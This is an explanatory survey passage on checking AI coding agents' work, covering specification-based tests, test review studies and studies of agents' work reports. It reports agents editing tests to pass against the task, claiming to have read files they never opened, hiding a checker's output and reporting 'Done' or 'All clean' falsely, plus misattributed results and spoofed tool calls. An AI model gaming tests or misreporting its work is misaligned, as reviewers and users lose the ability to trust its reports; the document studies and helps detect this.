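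The agent can propose the rules too. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) has an agent look for properties that the code is meant to have and test the most promising ones with Hypothesis. But an agent can invent a rule. The property-based generator tested in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) caught 28 of 30 bugs but also enforced requirements that weren't in the specification.

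Their main experiment compared tests that a model wrote from a short request, plus an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases, with tests it wrote from a written list of rules. The model never saw the code, and the researchers judged the final programs with their own hidden tests. Programs repaired using the rule-based tests were correct 38 percentage points more often than those repaired using the other tests. The rule-based tests rejected none of the already correct programs, while the others rejected 33%.

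The model with the rules had an obvious advantage, because the short requests left out edge cases that the rules covered. On algorithmic problems with complete descriptions, the rules made no difference. The specification didn't need to be formal. The model still caught 27 of the 30 bugs when it was given the specification as an ordinary paragraph, but only two when it was given a plan for the tests without the specification. A developer can probably get most of the benefit by adding a sentence such as "the shares must add up to the bill" to the request.

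Results are more mixed in real projects. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested four agents on turning written specifications into checks for 291 problems. The agents detected violations on most tasks, but none produced reliable checks on more than 63%, largely because the checks also enforced requirements that weren't in the specification. When such a check failed, the reviewer would have to work out whether the code or the check was wrong.

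Hidden tests that someone else writes from the requirement avoid the agent's misunderstandings, and the agent can't fit its code to inputs it hasn't seen. *SpecBench* (2026) gave agents visible tests for 30 large programming tasks and hid others. High scores on the visible tests could greatly overstate how well the programs met the specification, especially on longer tasks. Most failures came from features that didn't work together properly, rather than from deliberate exploitation of the tests.

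Hidden tests take work to write, and they can reject correct work over unstated details, as OpenAI found in its benchmark audits. A team might therefore hide only a few examples from the agent, choosing ones whose answers follow directly from the request. For the bill, one test that checked the total would have been enough.

### Reading the tests in place of the code

In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agent-generated code. Reading the tests instead may be quicker, if people can tell a correct test from an incorrect one.

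Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) studied this in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* with a system called TiCoder. A model writes several versions of a function, and TiCoder looks for a test on which they disagree, asks the user about it, and discards the versions that conflict with the reply. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a request for the elements that two lists share. If the lists are [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], it is unclear whether the answer should contain one 2 or two.

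Fifteen Python programmers, nine of them from academia, did three short tasks. In each task they looked for the correct function among five, of which four were faulty ones from GPT-3.5. Every participant worked once under each of these conditions:

| Before choosing a function | Average correctness (0–1) | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests to judge | 0.40 | 328 seconds | 45 |
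| Judge whether two tests are right | 0.84 | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supply the expected results for two tests | 0.64 | 254 seconds | 30 |

Judging tests roughly doubled correctness, and both versions of TiCoder reduced mental load. The differences in time and the gain in correctness from supplying results could be due to chance. TiCoder removed some wrong functions before participants chose, which made the choice easier, and participants could still read and run the remaining code. The study therefore supports using tests alongside short functions, but it provides little evidence about accepting a long change without reading it.

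In one test, the smallest whole number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6], counting from 0, was correctly given as 0. Everyone who saw that answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. Some of those who accepted 0 may not have worked it out, and Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted a test that gave 3.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written check on its result, and asked whether the check was right. Participants judged 74% of the correct checks accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about as well as guessing. They were equally confident when judging correct and incorrect checks.

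The errors were easy to overlook. One function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. An AI-written check for it skipped pairs of equal numbers, so it would reject the correct answer for a list containing 5 twice. Plain-English explanations didn't improve accuracy overall, and poor ones made participants more confident than having no explanation did.

These checks were general rules, whereas TiCoder's tests were single examples, which may be easier to judge. A drawback of property-based tests is that the rules covering the most inputs may also be the ones reviewers misread. Before approving a rule, a reviewer can work through one or two cases by hand, preferably before looking at the program's answer.

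Tests are worth reading in place of the code when the expected result is much simpler than the code that produces it. A program that finds the shortest route between two towns may take hundreds of lines, but its tests can be a few small maps with known answers, which fit on one page. Tests are less helpful when they consist mostly of setup, such as creating imaginary customers and accounts. AI-written tests also tend to be long. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) found that they had more code and more checks than human-written tests, though simpler logic.

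*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) gives average figures for test suites by three agents and by people:

| Author | Mutation score | Tests | Lines of test code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 75.2% | 503 | 4,110 |
| Cursor | 64.7% | 210 | 2,442 |
| Codex | 54.6% | 58 | 777 |
| People | 56.6% | 752 | 3,522 |

Codex nearly matched the human score with less than a quarter as many lines. Claude's suites detected many more faults but were over five times as long as Codex's. Few reviewers would read 4,110 lines of tests instead of the change itself. They could run all the tests and read only those that cover the new requirements.

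Mocks, which are stand-ins for other parts of a program, give reviewers more to read, because a reviewer has to compare a mock with the part it replaces to know what the test proves. A test of an online shop might replace the payment service with a mock that approves every card. The test is then faster and doesn't charge anyone, but it doesn't show that the shop works with the real service. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* found that 36% of agents' test commits add mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits.

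### Edits to existing tests

Agents sometimes make tests pass without meeting the specification. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by altering the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written task. Its instructions gave the written task priority, so an agent could pass only by violating it. With one wrong expected value per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench's real projects but only 2.9% of those based on short programming problems.

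These figures don't show how often agents do this in everyday work, because ordinary tests seldom contradict the request. Newer models may also behave differently. The agents received feedback after each failure and could retry up to ten times. Real agents often work this way, and a hard task could put them under similar pressure. In a version of the project tasks where the tests contradicted each other, letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help reduced its rate from 54% to 9%.

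Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting them read but not change the tests restored their performance on those tasks, though it didn't prevent every violation.

Reviewers can protect themselves by reading every edit to an existing test, even if they plan to rely on the test results for the rest of the change. For example, an agent might change a test's expected result from [334, 333, 333] to [333, 333, 333]. The whole suite then passes, and the edit is only one line in what may be a very long diff. Deleted and disabled tests need the same attention, because they no longer check anything.

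The team can also run the tests as they were before the agent started on the new code. Each failure points to behaviour that the agent changed, and the reviewer can look for a reason in the request. If the request doesn't explain the new expected value, the reviewer should restore the old test and ask why the agent changed it.

Sometimes the old test is wrong, as were the tests that protected bugs in Charoosaei and colleagues' study. An agent that corrects the bill-splitting function has to change the test's expected result from [333, 333, 333] to [334, 333, 333], and the suite passes both before and after. To tell which version is right, the reviewer has to check the request to see whether the shares must add up to the bill.

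## How often agents misreport their own work

A reviewer who accepts "all tests pass" without rerunning the tests or checking what changed in them is relying on the agent's work report. Several studies from 2026 compared such reports with the underlying records and found false or unsupported claims much more often than Gong and colleagues, who flagged 1.7% of pull request descriptions.

### What a work report contains and who reads it

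A work report usually lists what the agent did, what it checked and any work that remains. For the bill-splitting function in the previous section, it might read: "Added split_bill, which shares a bill evenly. Added a test, which passes. Nothing left to do." The reviewer can find the function and the test in the diff and rerun the test. The report's last sentence is harder to check, and it is false because of the missing penny.

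Developers rarely watch their agents work, so the report is often the only text anyone reads. Yang and colleagues also point to "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want in ordinary language and barely look at the code. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a set of real conversations between developers and coding agents, agents wrote virtually all of the committed code in 41% of sessions.

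Other agents read the reports too. When a task runs over several sessions, an agent that starts fresh depends on notes from the earlier ones. If an earlier agent wrongly noted that a feature works, the new agent will probably build on it without checking.

### Unfaithful reports and failed work

An agent can do the work correctly and still misreport it. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent created and correctly saved four new to-do files, then reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. An agent can also fail at a task and report the failure accurately.

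Checking the work therefore doesn't show whether the report is accurate. Passing tests give the reviewer some evidence about the code, but none about whether the agent deployed it, looked at every file or found the real cause of the bug. Even when the work is good, a false report can do damage later. For example, the wrong count had also gone into the project's status file, where the next person or agent to plan the work would have found it.

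### What agents get wrong

To find out which claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues needed cases where they could be confident that the agent had made a false or unsupported one. They started with 1,221 examples of inaccurate self-reporting that Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had labelled for *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. From these, they kept cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They could classify 339 of the disputed claims, which fell into four categories:

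| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported that all changes to a web page were in place, but some of the page's input boxes were unchanged |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported "All clean" after hiding most of a code checker's output |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent named one audio component as the cause of silence without ruling out the others |
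| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported that a new fix was running and healthy, but the health check was for the older version |

The counts add up to more than 339 because some claims belong to more than one category.

Agents overstated success in several ways. In 110 claims, the agent said the work was complete or correct when a required part was missing or wrong. In 71, the agent promised something that the program didn't do under some condition the task included. For example, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The search page still requested 100 results, so the new default had no effect there. In another 56 claims, the agent treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result.

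In one case of unfinished work, a user wanted an agent to resolve conflicts in a pull request from an outside contributor. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, pushed the result and reported "Done". But the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's fork (their own copy of the project), and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main project. After the user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts, the agent pushed to another branch, which also had no effect, before it worked out that it needed to push to the fork.

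Another user had a plugin that made OpenCode, a coding tool, hang on startup. The agent rebuilt the plugin and started it in 19 milliseconds with a mock client in place of OpenCode. It then reported that the plugin should now start normally. The user tried it immediately, and it hung. An accurate report would have given the result with the mock client and said that nobody had yet tried the rebuilt plugin in OpenCode.

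Rerunning the agent's checks wouldn't have exposed either error, because the checks did pass. The users found the errors by looking at the pull request and starting the program.

The 69.3% applies only to errors that a user noticed and the agent admitted. Users soon find out when a feature doesn't work, but they may never learn that the agent credited information to the wrong file. Overstated success therefore probably makes up less than 69.3% of all unfaithful claims.

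### How many reports contain a false claim

The disputed claims can't show how common the problem is, so Yang and colleagues also drew a random sample of 500 *SWE-chat* sessions, excluding those already used. They took one work report from each session where possible, for a total of 435. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and command results that came before it, and another verified the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they supported, but the lack of a test wasn't enough by itself.

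By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. A reviewer who finds one unfaithful claim in a report has good reason to look for others, since 100 of the 162 contained more than one.

The researchers couldn't settle every claim from the records, and they may have missed some, so the true share could be higher. But the figure gives a wrong file count the same weight as a failed deployment. Yang and colleagues don't say how many of the 162 reports would have led someone to a bad decision, which a reviewer would most like to know. The sessions also come from public projects whose developers chose to share their logs, and company projects may differ.

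### What a challenge costs

Yang and colleagues followed 286 of the disputed cases to see what happened after the misleading report. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. In the slowest tenth, recorded time exceeded 32 minutes.

The recorded time covers the agent's responses and commands but not the time the user spent reading, testing or typing, so the amount of time the user lost is unknown. Some of the recorded work would have been necessary even if the agent had reported honestly. In the pull request case, for example, the agent would still have had to find the right branch and push to it.

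Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in a sample from other sessions. The false reports probably explain only part of the difference, because a plugin that still hangs would annoy its user even if the agent described it accurately. False claims that nobody challenged could do more harm, but a study of challenged claims can't measure that.

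### Claims to have read every file

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, concentrated on one kind of claim, which a transcript can settle without much judgement. They asked agents to review a set of files, checked which files the agents had opened, and compared this with what the agents reported. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios:

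- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a security review of a cloud infrastructure configuration (100 files)
- a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files)
- a check of a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next stretch of work, based on its backlog (519 documents)

The researchers planted one to four defects in each set. They ran eight proprietary models in their makers' command-line tools and four open-weight models (which anyone can download) in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three involving code, which left 1,140 runs. Each scenario's files would fit into the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review and did not pressure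 them to claim more than they had done.

A file counted as touched if the output of the agent's commands included at least one line found in no other file, so a single line from a file of several hundred was enough. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% saw less than half of the lines.

Even with this generous rule, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). A language model then judged what the agents had told the user about their coverage in those incomplete runs. In 52.8% of them, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs (the figures differ slightly due to rounding), or about 55% of all runs.

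Some of the claims were far from true. Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full, but it had opened only one. Claude Opus 5 stated that it had read all 221 files of the payments service, "not a sample", but it had never opened 46 of them.

Other reports were misleading even though they contained no false statements. GPT-5.6-terra wrote, accurately, that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had not opened 85 of the files. A program can compile a file without showing its contents to the agent. The agent's statement would count as faithful under the definition used here.

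The models differed a lot, both in how many files they opened and in how they described the gaps:

| Model | Touched every file (all runs) | Falsely claimed a full review (incomplete runs) | Didn't mention the gap (incomplete runs) | Misleading (incomplete runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
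| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |

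Grok 4.6 seldom made a false claim about how much it had read, but it usually didn't mention what it had skipped. Claude Opus 5 either admitted the gap or falsely claimed to have read everything. Counting only false statements would make Grok look like the most honest of the twelve models, but Opus 5 misled its user less often.

These percentages don't apply to everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the sets of files large and deeply nested, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the scenarios harder for Anthropic's models.

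### What the unread files concealed

Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% that complete runs missed. An agent might have good reason to think a file it skips doesn't matter, but the higher miss rate suggests that some skipped files did.

The agents missed defects mostly because they hadn't read the relevant lines. When an agent had seen all the lines that revealed a defect, it reported the defect 83.2% of the time. Otherwise it did so only 1.8% of the time. Runs that admitted their gaps missed the largest share of defects, 76.8%, partly because many of them were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to find. Admitting gaps is still useful, because a user who knows that 113 proofs are unread can send the agent back to read them or ask someone else to, while one who believes the agent has read everything has no reason to.

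Even the complete runs missed almost a third of the defects. One reason appears in the proof reviews. When Smyth and colleagues asked a model to approve a single faulty proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step correctly, found nothing wrong, and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the one on the page, but they haven't shown this.

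### Delegating the reading

Agents can delegate part of a job to subagents, which are other agents that do the work and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested whether delegation helps by running six models 1,200 times, requiring it in half of the runs and prohibiting it in the other half.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete runs (of 600) | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading, as a share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
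| Misleading, as a share of all runs (calculated) | 46% | 31% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty, because the agents disclosed the remaining gaps less often. The number of misleading reports, in the third row, matters more to someone who has to use the reports. Requiring subagents cut that number by about a third, simply because more of the reviews were complete.

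Disclosure may have dropped among the Claude models because an agent that delegates its reading knows what its subagents told it but may not know which files they opened. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The experiment didn't test whether delegation explains the drop.

### Complaints in 20,574 sessions

To study false reports from the developer's side, Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public projects and used GPT-5.4 to find every point where a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. A second pass removed episodes without enough evidence, leaving 16,118.

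The agent misreported its own work in 22.58% of these episodes, usually by claiming success too early. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misunderstanding what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. In over a quarter of the misreporting episodes, the agent also broke an instruction, for example by failing to meet a requirement and then reporting that it had met it.

The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not sessions. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, which would affect at most 18% of sessions even if each occurred in a different one. The count leaves out false reports that nobody noticed or that a developer fixed without comment.

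This study is thin evidence that the problem is growing, though Yang and colleagues cite it as such. Misreporting made up a larger share of complaints over time, but when Tang and colleagues examined code editors and command-line tools separately, the rise wasn't statistically significant in either. A change in the mix of tools may explain part of the trend, because misreporting is a larger share of complaints about command-line agents (26.66%, compared with 20.36% in editors) and those sessions come mostly from the later months. Total complaints per user message also fell over the period, so developers may not have met false reports any more often.

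The two studies aren't independent either. Yang and colleagues took their disputed claims from Tang and colleagues' cases, and both studies use *SWE-chat*.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Agents also run experiments and write up the results as research papers. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted 15 open scientific problems. An AI judge had checked whether each paper matched the work behind it, and 21 of the 135 papers passed.

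To find out whether such failures were invented results, Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 256 numbers from 18 papers and looked for each one in the files that the agent's experiments had produced. After they excluded settings and other numbers that weren't results, 158 had the right source and 53 didn't. Forty-seven of those 53 were in the agent's files, but as the result of a different experiment, measurement or run. The other six weren't in the files, possibly because the agent had calculated them while writing and never saved them.

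The sample had a higher share of easily traced numbers than the papers as a whole. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers came from the wrong source.

One paper reported a score for the agent's new method that belonged to the baseline the method was supposed to beat. Another reported that a technique multiplied the number of operations by 1.57, but the only matching figure in the files was a step's running time of 1.57 seconds. A reader who searched the files for "1.57" would find it and might take that as confirmation. A check that only searched for the value would have accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

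The report of a healthy service in Yang and colleagues' study is the same kind of error, since the result was real but came from an older version. Such errors were much rarer in that study, at 8.3% of disputed claims. One likely reason is that users only challenge what they notice, and a number from the wrong experiment looks just like one from the right experiment. A research paper also contains far more numbers to mix up than a coding report does.

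### Why these rates are so far above 1.7%

The percentages in these studies differ enormously, partly because they are shares of different things:

| Study | Text | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Pull request descriptions | Descriptions that an automatic score flagged | 1.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | Work reports | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 37.2% |
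| Smyth and colleagues | Reports on file reviews | Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80.4% |
| Tang and colleagues | Messages during coding sessions | Developers' complaints that involved misreporting | 22.6% |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Research papers | Unsupported numbers that came from the wrong source | 81% |

The last two rows don't show how often agents make errors, because they count only cases in which something had already gone wrong. The 80.4% leaves out every run in which the agent touched all the files. The closest comparison is therefore between 37.2% and 1.7%, which still differ by a factor of about 22.

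Part of the gap arises because a work report also covers events that the diff doesn't record. An agent could have described the merged code perfectly and still wrongly reported that the code had reached the contributor's pull request.

Another part of the gap comes from counting whole reports instead of individual claims. The reports that Yang and colleagues used to test an automatic detector had about six checkable claims each, and a report counted as unfaithful if even one claim was. If each of six claims had an independent 2% chance of being false, about 11% of reports would contain a false one. But this can't explain most of the gap, because the detector's published error rates imply that about 20% of the individual claims were unfaithful, still far above 1.7%.

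The method of checking probably matters most. Gong and colleagues scored descriptions without comparing individual sentences with the code, so "Fixed the plugin so that it starts normally" would probably pass if the diff changed the plugin. Yang and colleagues compared individual claims with the agent's records, so they could tell that the agent had tested the plugin only with a mock client.

Even two methods that measure the same thing can give very different rates. Alfaqeeh and colleagues used a second AI judge to assess 30 of the research papers against the same criteria. The second judge passed 12, and the original judge had passed six.

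Nobody has applied both Gong and colleagues' and Yang and colleagues' methods to the same texts, so we can't say how much of the gap each difference explains. For a reviewer with a report from an ordinary coding session, 37% is the more relevant starting point.

### Possible causes

One proposed cause is that training rewards agents for appearing to succeed. In training, a model attempts many tasks and a grader scores the results. If an agent reads only 74 of 240 files, and the grader relies on the final message and can't tell how many were read, "I read all 240" may earn a higher score than "I read 74". The model would then learn to claim that it read every file instead of admitting that it skipped some.

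Smyth and colleagues also suggest a version in which no grader is fooled. If the training tasks are so easy that the model always finishes them, its reports of completion are always accurate, and it never has to learn the difference between finishing and saying that it has finished. The difference appears only when someone later gives it a long, tedious task.

Neither Smyth and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues tested these explanations. The most direct support comes from OpenAI, which, according to Smyth and colleagues, attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues also cite experiments by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without making them correspondingly more accurate. Those experiments show that training can have this effect, but not that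 it explains false work reports.

OpenAI responded to the problem with o3 by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, gave a misleading report in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. This suggests that learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach a model to admit that it stopped halfway through a possible one. Nobody has tested the same models without the new training, so it may still have had some effect.

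Researchers have tested some other explanations, with mostly negative results:

- **Too much text.** The proprietary models in OverclaimBench had room for every file in their context windows, so a lack of space doesn't explain why they left files unopened.
- **Weak models.** In neither the Claude nor the GPT family did the more capable models disclose their gaps more often once they had left a review incomplete.
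- **Long runs.** In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study, the median run took 2.3 hours for papers that passed the integrity check and 9.2 hours for those that failed. However, the relationship disappeared once the researchers took account of which agent wrote the paper and which problem it worked on.

Poor record-keeping is a plausible cause of misattributed numbers. An agent may run dozens of similar experiments, save the results under similar names and copy numbers into the paper from the wrong file. Alfaqeeh and colleagues think inserting numbers directly from the result files would prevent most of these errors, but they haven't tried it.

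## Tying each claim in a report to evidence

Copying numbers straight from result files protects one kind of claim. For work reports in general, Yang and colleagues recommend that any claim of finished or working code name the version it concerns, the conditions under which the agent checked it, the record that supports it and whatever remains unverified. With the user's request and the claim itself, that makes six fields:

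| Field | What goes in it | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The part of the task that the claim answers | The user's message, word for word |
| Claim | One statement that could turn out to be false | The agent |
| Evidence | The command with its output, or the file and lines | The tool's log |
| Version | The commit, branch or running copy that the agent checked | The tool's log |
| Conditions | The inputs, settings and environment of the check | The log where possible, otherwise the agent |
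| Not verified | Anything the request needs that no check covered | The agent |

Software can copy a command's output or record the current commit without a model deciding what to write. It can't fill in the last field, because a log has no entries for checks that nobody ran, so the reviewer still depends on the agent's judgement for that field.

### "All clean" and "Done", rewritten

Two reports from Yang and colleagues' collection show what the fields add. In one, an agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and untidy formatting, but kept only the output lines containing "Checked". That left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The build and some other checks also succeeded, and the agent reported "All clean." The other is the "Done" report from the previous section, where the agent merged an outside contributor's changes and pushed the result to the wrong place.

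| Field | "All clean" | "Done" |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Make sure the project passes its checks (assumed) | Resolve the conflicts in the contributor's pull request |
| Claim | Biome ran on 236 files | The agent merged the changes and pushed them |
| Evidence | The one line of output that the agent kept | 225 passing tests and the output of the push command |
| Version | The files as they stood when Biome ran | The merge commit, on a new branch in the main project |
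| Conditions | A filter hid the rest of Biome's output | The tests ran on the agent's own copy |
| Not verified | Whether Biome found any errors | Whether the pull request now contains the merge |

In the first rewrite, the reviewer can see that Biome finished but not what it found. The rewrite still doesn't show the formatting error that a later check found, so someone has to run Biome again without the filter to see it. A hurried reader could also take "No fixes applied" to mean that nothing needed fixing, although Biome can print that line alongside a list of errors.

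In the second account, a reader who knows that the pull request tracks a branch in the contributor's fork can see the mistake in the version field, but only if the field comes from the push command's output. The agent believed it had delivered the work, so from memory it might have written "the pull request's branch". A reader can't tell from either account whether the agent resolved the conflicts correctly. The merge could have dropped a line of the contributor's code that none of the 225 tests cover.

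Some errors don't appear in any field of the report. The agent that removed the ownership check from the invoice export could have filled in all six fields accurately for its claims about JSON and CSV. Those fields wouldn't have shown the removal, because the agent made no claim about ownership.

### Checking one claim at a time

A person or a model can make the same comparison for an ordinary report written in prose:

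1. Split the report into statements that can each be true or false.
2. For each statement, find the commands, results and file contents in the transcript that bear on it.
3. Judge whether those records cover the same object, conditions and version as the statement.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims matters because the sentence can be mostly true. One agent reported "7 locations updated" after adding a tooltip to a web page, but at one location, a button on a chart, it had only imported the tooltip's code and never displayed it. A checker that judges the whole sentence has to either reject good work or accept a false claim.

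Most of the difficulty is in the last step, because the records often contain real work that doesn't quite match the claim. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a user wanted the reason for an error to appear in the card for choosing an AI model. The agent instead edited a similar list on the settings page, but reported that the reason would now appear in the card.

Another agent had to give database tables the same indexes (structures that speed up searches) whether the tables were new, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But the tests didn't cover tables that already had a certain kind of key, and for those tables the code stopped before adding the indexes.

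A third agent said that a fix was "already on that PR", but the team had merged the pull request more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix, so the fix was on the branch but missing from the merged version.

A checker that only looked for a related edit, a passing test or a successful push would have accepted all three claims. A checker also needs to be able to leave a claim undecided when the surviving records don't show whether it's true.

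### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues automated this procedure in a tool called FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. The tool receives a report and the part of the transcript before it. It picks out the checkable claims, looks for the kinds of error the researchers had found in earlier cases, and gives a verdict on each claim with the evidence and a reason. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

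They scored both methods against their own labels for 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from the published rates.

| | FaithDetector | Plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged, of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake, of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
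| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the method flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were right. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

FaithDetector's F1 is 88.91% on unfaithful claims and 97.21% on faithful ones. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, so the easier task of recognising faithful claims raises it. A reviewer should pay more attention to the recall of 86.98% on unfaithful claims, which means that FaithDetector missed about 13% of them.

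The flags could still save a lot of checking. A reviewer who checked only the flagged claims would examine 463 instead of 2,356, or roughly one per report. Of the unflagged claims, 63 (3.3%) were unfaithful, compared with 20.5% of all claims. Those 63 could affect at most 63 of the 409 reports, or 15%.

One claim it caught was that a list had "infinite scroll", meaning more items load as the user scrolls down. The code loaded more items only when the user pressed a "Load more" button. Asking the plain question revealed nothing clearly wrong with that report.

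FaithDetector was too strict about another report, in which the agent claimed that installing a project's packages had created package-lock.json. The transcript showed that the file didn't exist beforehand and that the installation succeeded, which would normally create the file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards. A reviewer can dismiss such an alarm in seconds, but if developers trained agents to avoid alarms, the agents might learn to run many unnecessary checks.

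Both methods used GPT-6 Astra, so FaithDetector's advantage comes from the procedure rather than a stronger model. It's less clear which part of the procedure helps. FaithDetector has a list of typical errors and has to judge every claim, while a model asked to find "any" unfaithful claims may stop after a few. The scores leave out the claims that the researchers couldn't settle, which may be the ones reviewers most need help with.

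### What the tools record and what a model infers

A test result quoted in a report may be a copy of the real output or something the agent wrote from memory, and the two can look identical. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that keeps recorded evidence separate from interpretation. It runs beside an unmodified coding agent and saves an exact copy of the transcript. Ordinary software that uses no model then sorts the copy into messages, commands and results, and lists any parts it doesn't recognise.

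A language model arranges these records as a graph. It groups related records, adds the files and charts that the agent used or produced, and draws labelled links between them. For example, "checked_by" connects a change to the test that checked it, and "supports" connects a finding to a claim. A reviewer can start from a claim in the agent's final message and follow the links back to the original records.

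In one of the paper's two case studies, an agent working on NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, added a function that finds a shortest path through a given list of points in order. The function's tests passed. The agent then checked how the library's other functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and another test, and ran the tests again. Its final message mentioned only one passing run. The graph showed both runs and which behaviour each had covered, so a reviewer could fill in the conditions field without relying on the agent's account.

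Kim and colleagues warn that the groups and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, because a model generates them. A record shows that a test ran and what it printed, but a "supports" link is only a model's judgment that the test is relevant to the claim. The system therefore lets reviewers inspect how it built the graph. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation that found spoofed tool calls in some agents' transcripts, so a team should keep these records where the agent can't edit them.

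### Keeping a ledger during the work

An agent could also use a record of missing evidence before it writes its report. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Is Enough Not Enough?* with search agents, which answer questions by searching the web. They used 215 questions whose answers had to meet at least three separate requirements.

Their ledger has two entries for each requirement. One records whether the search results satisfy it, refute it or leave it unknown. The other records whether the agent affirms it, denies it or hasn't addressed it. Ko and colleagues call it a bare assertion when the agent affirms a requirement whose evidence is unknown. They call an answer underverified if the evidence for any requirement is missing or negative, even if the answer is right. The best existing agent they tested gave underverified answers to 52.1% of the questions.

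The researchers then showed agents the evidence entries while they worked. With the larger of two open-weight models, underverified answers fell from 76.3% to 49.8% and correct answers rose from 39.1% to 50.7%. The best agent hardly changed; its underverified answers fell only to 51.4%.

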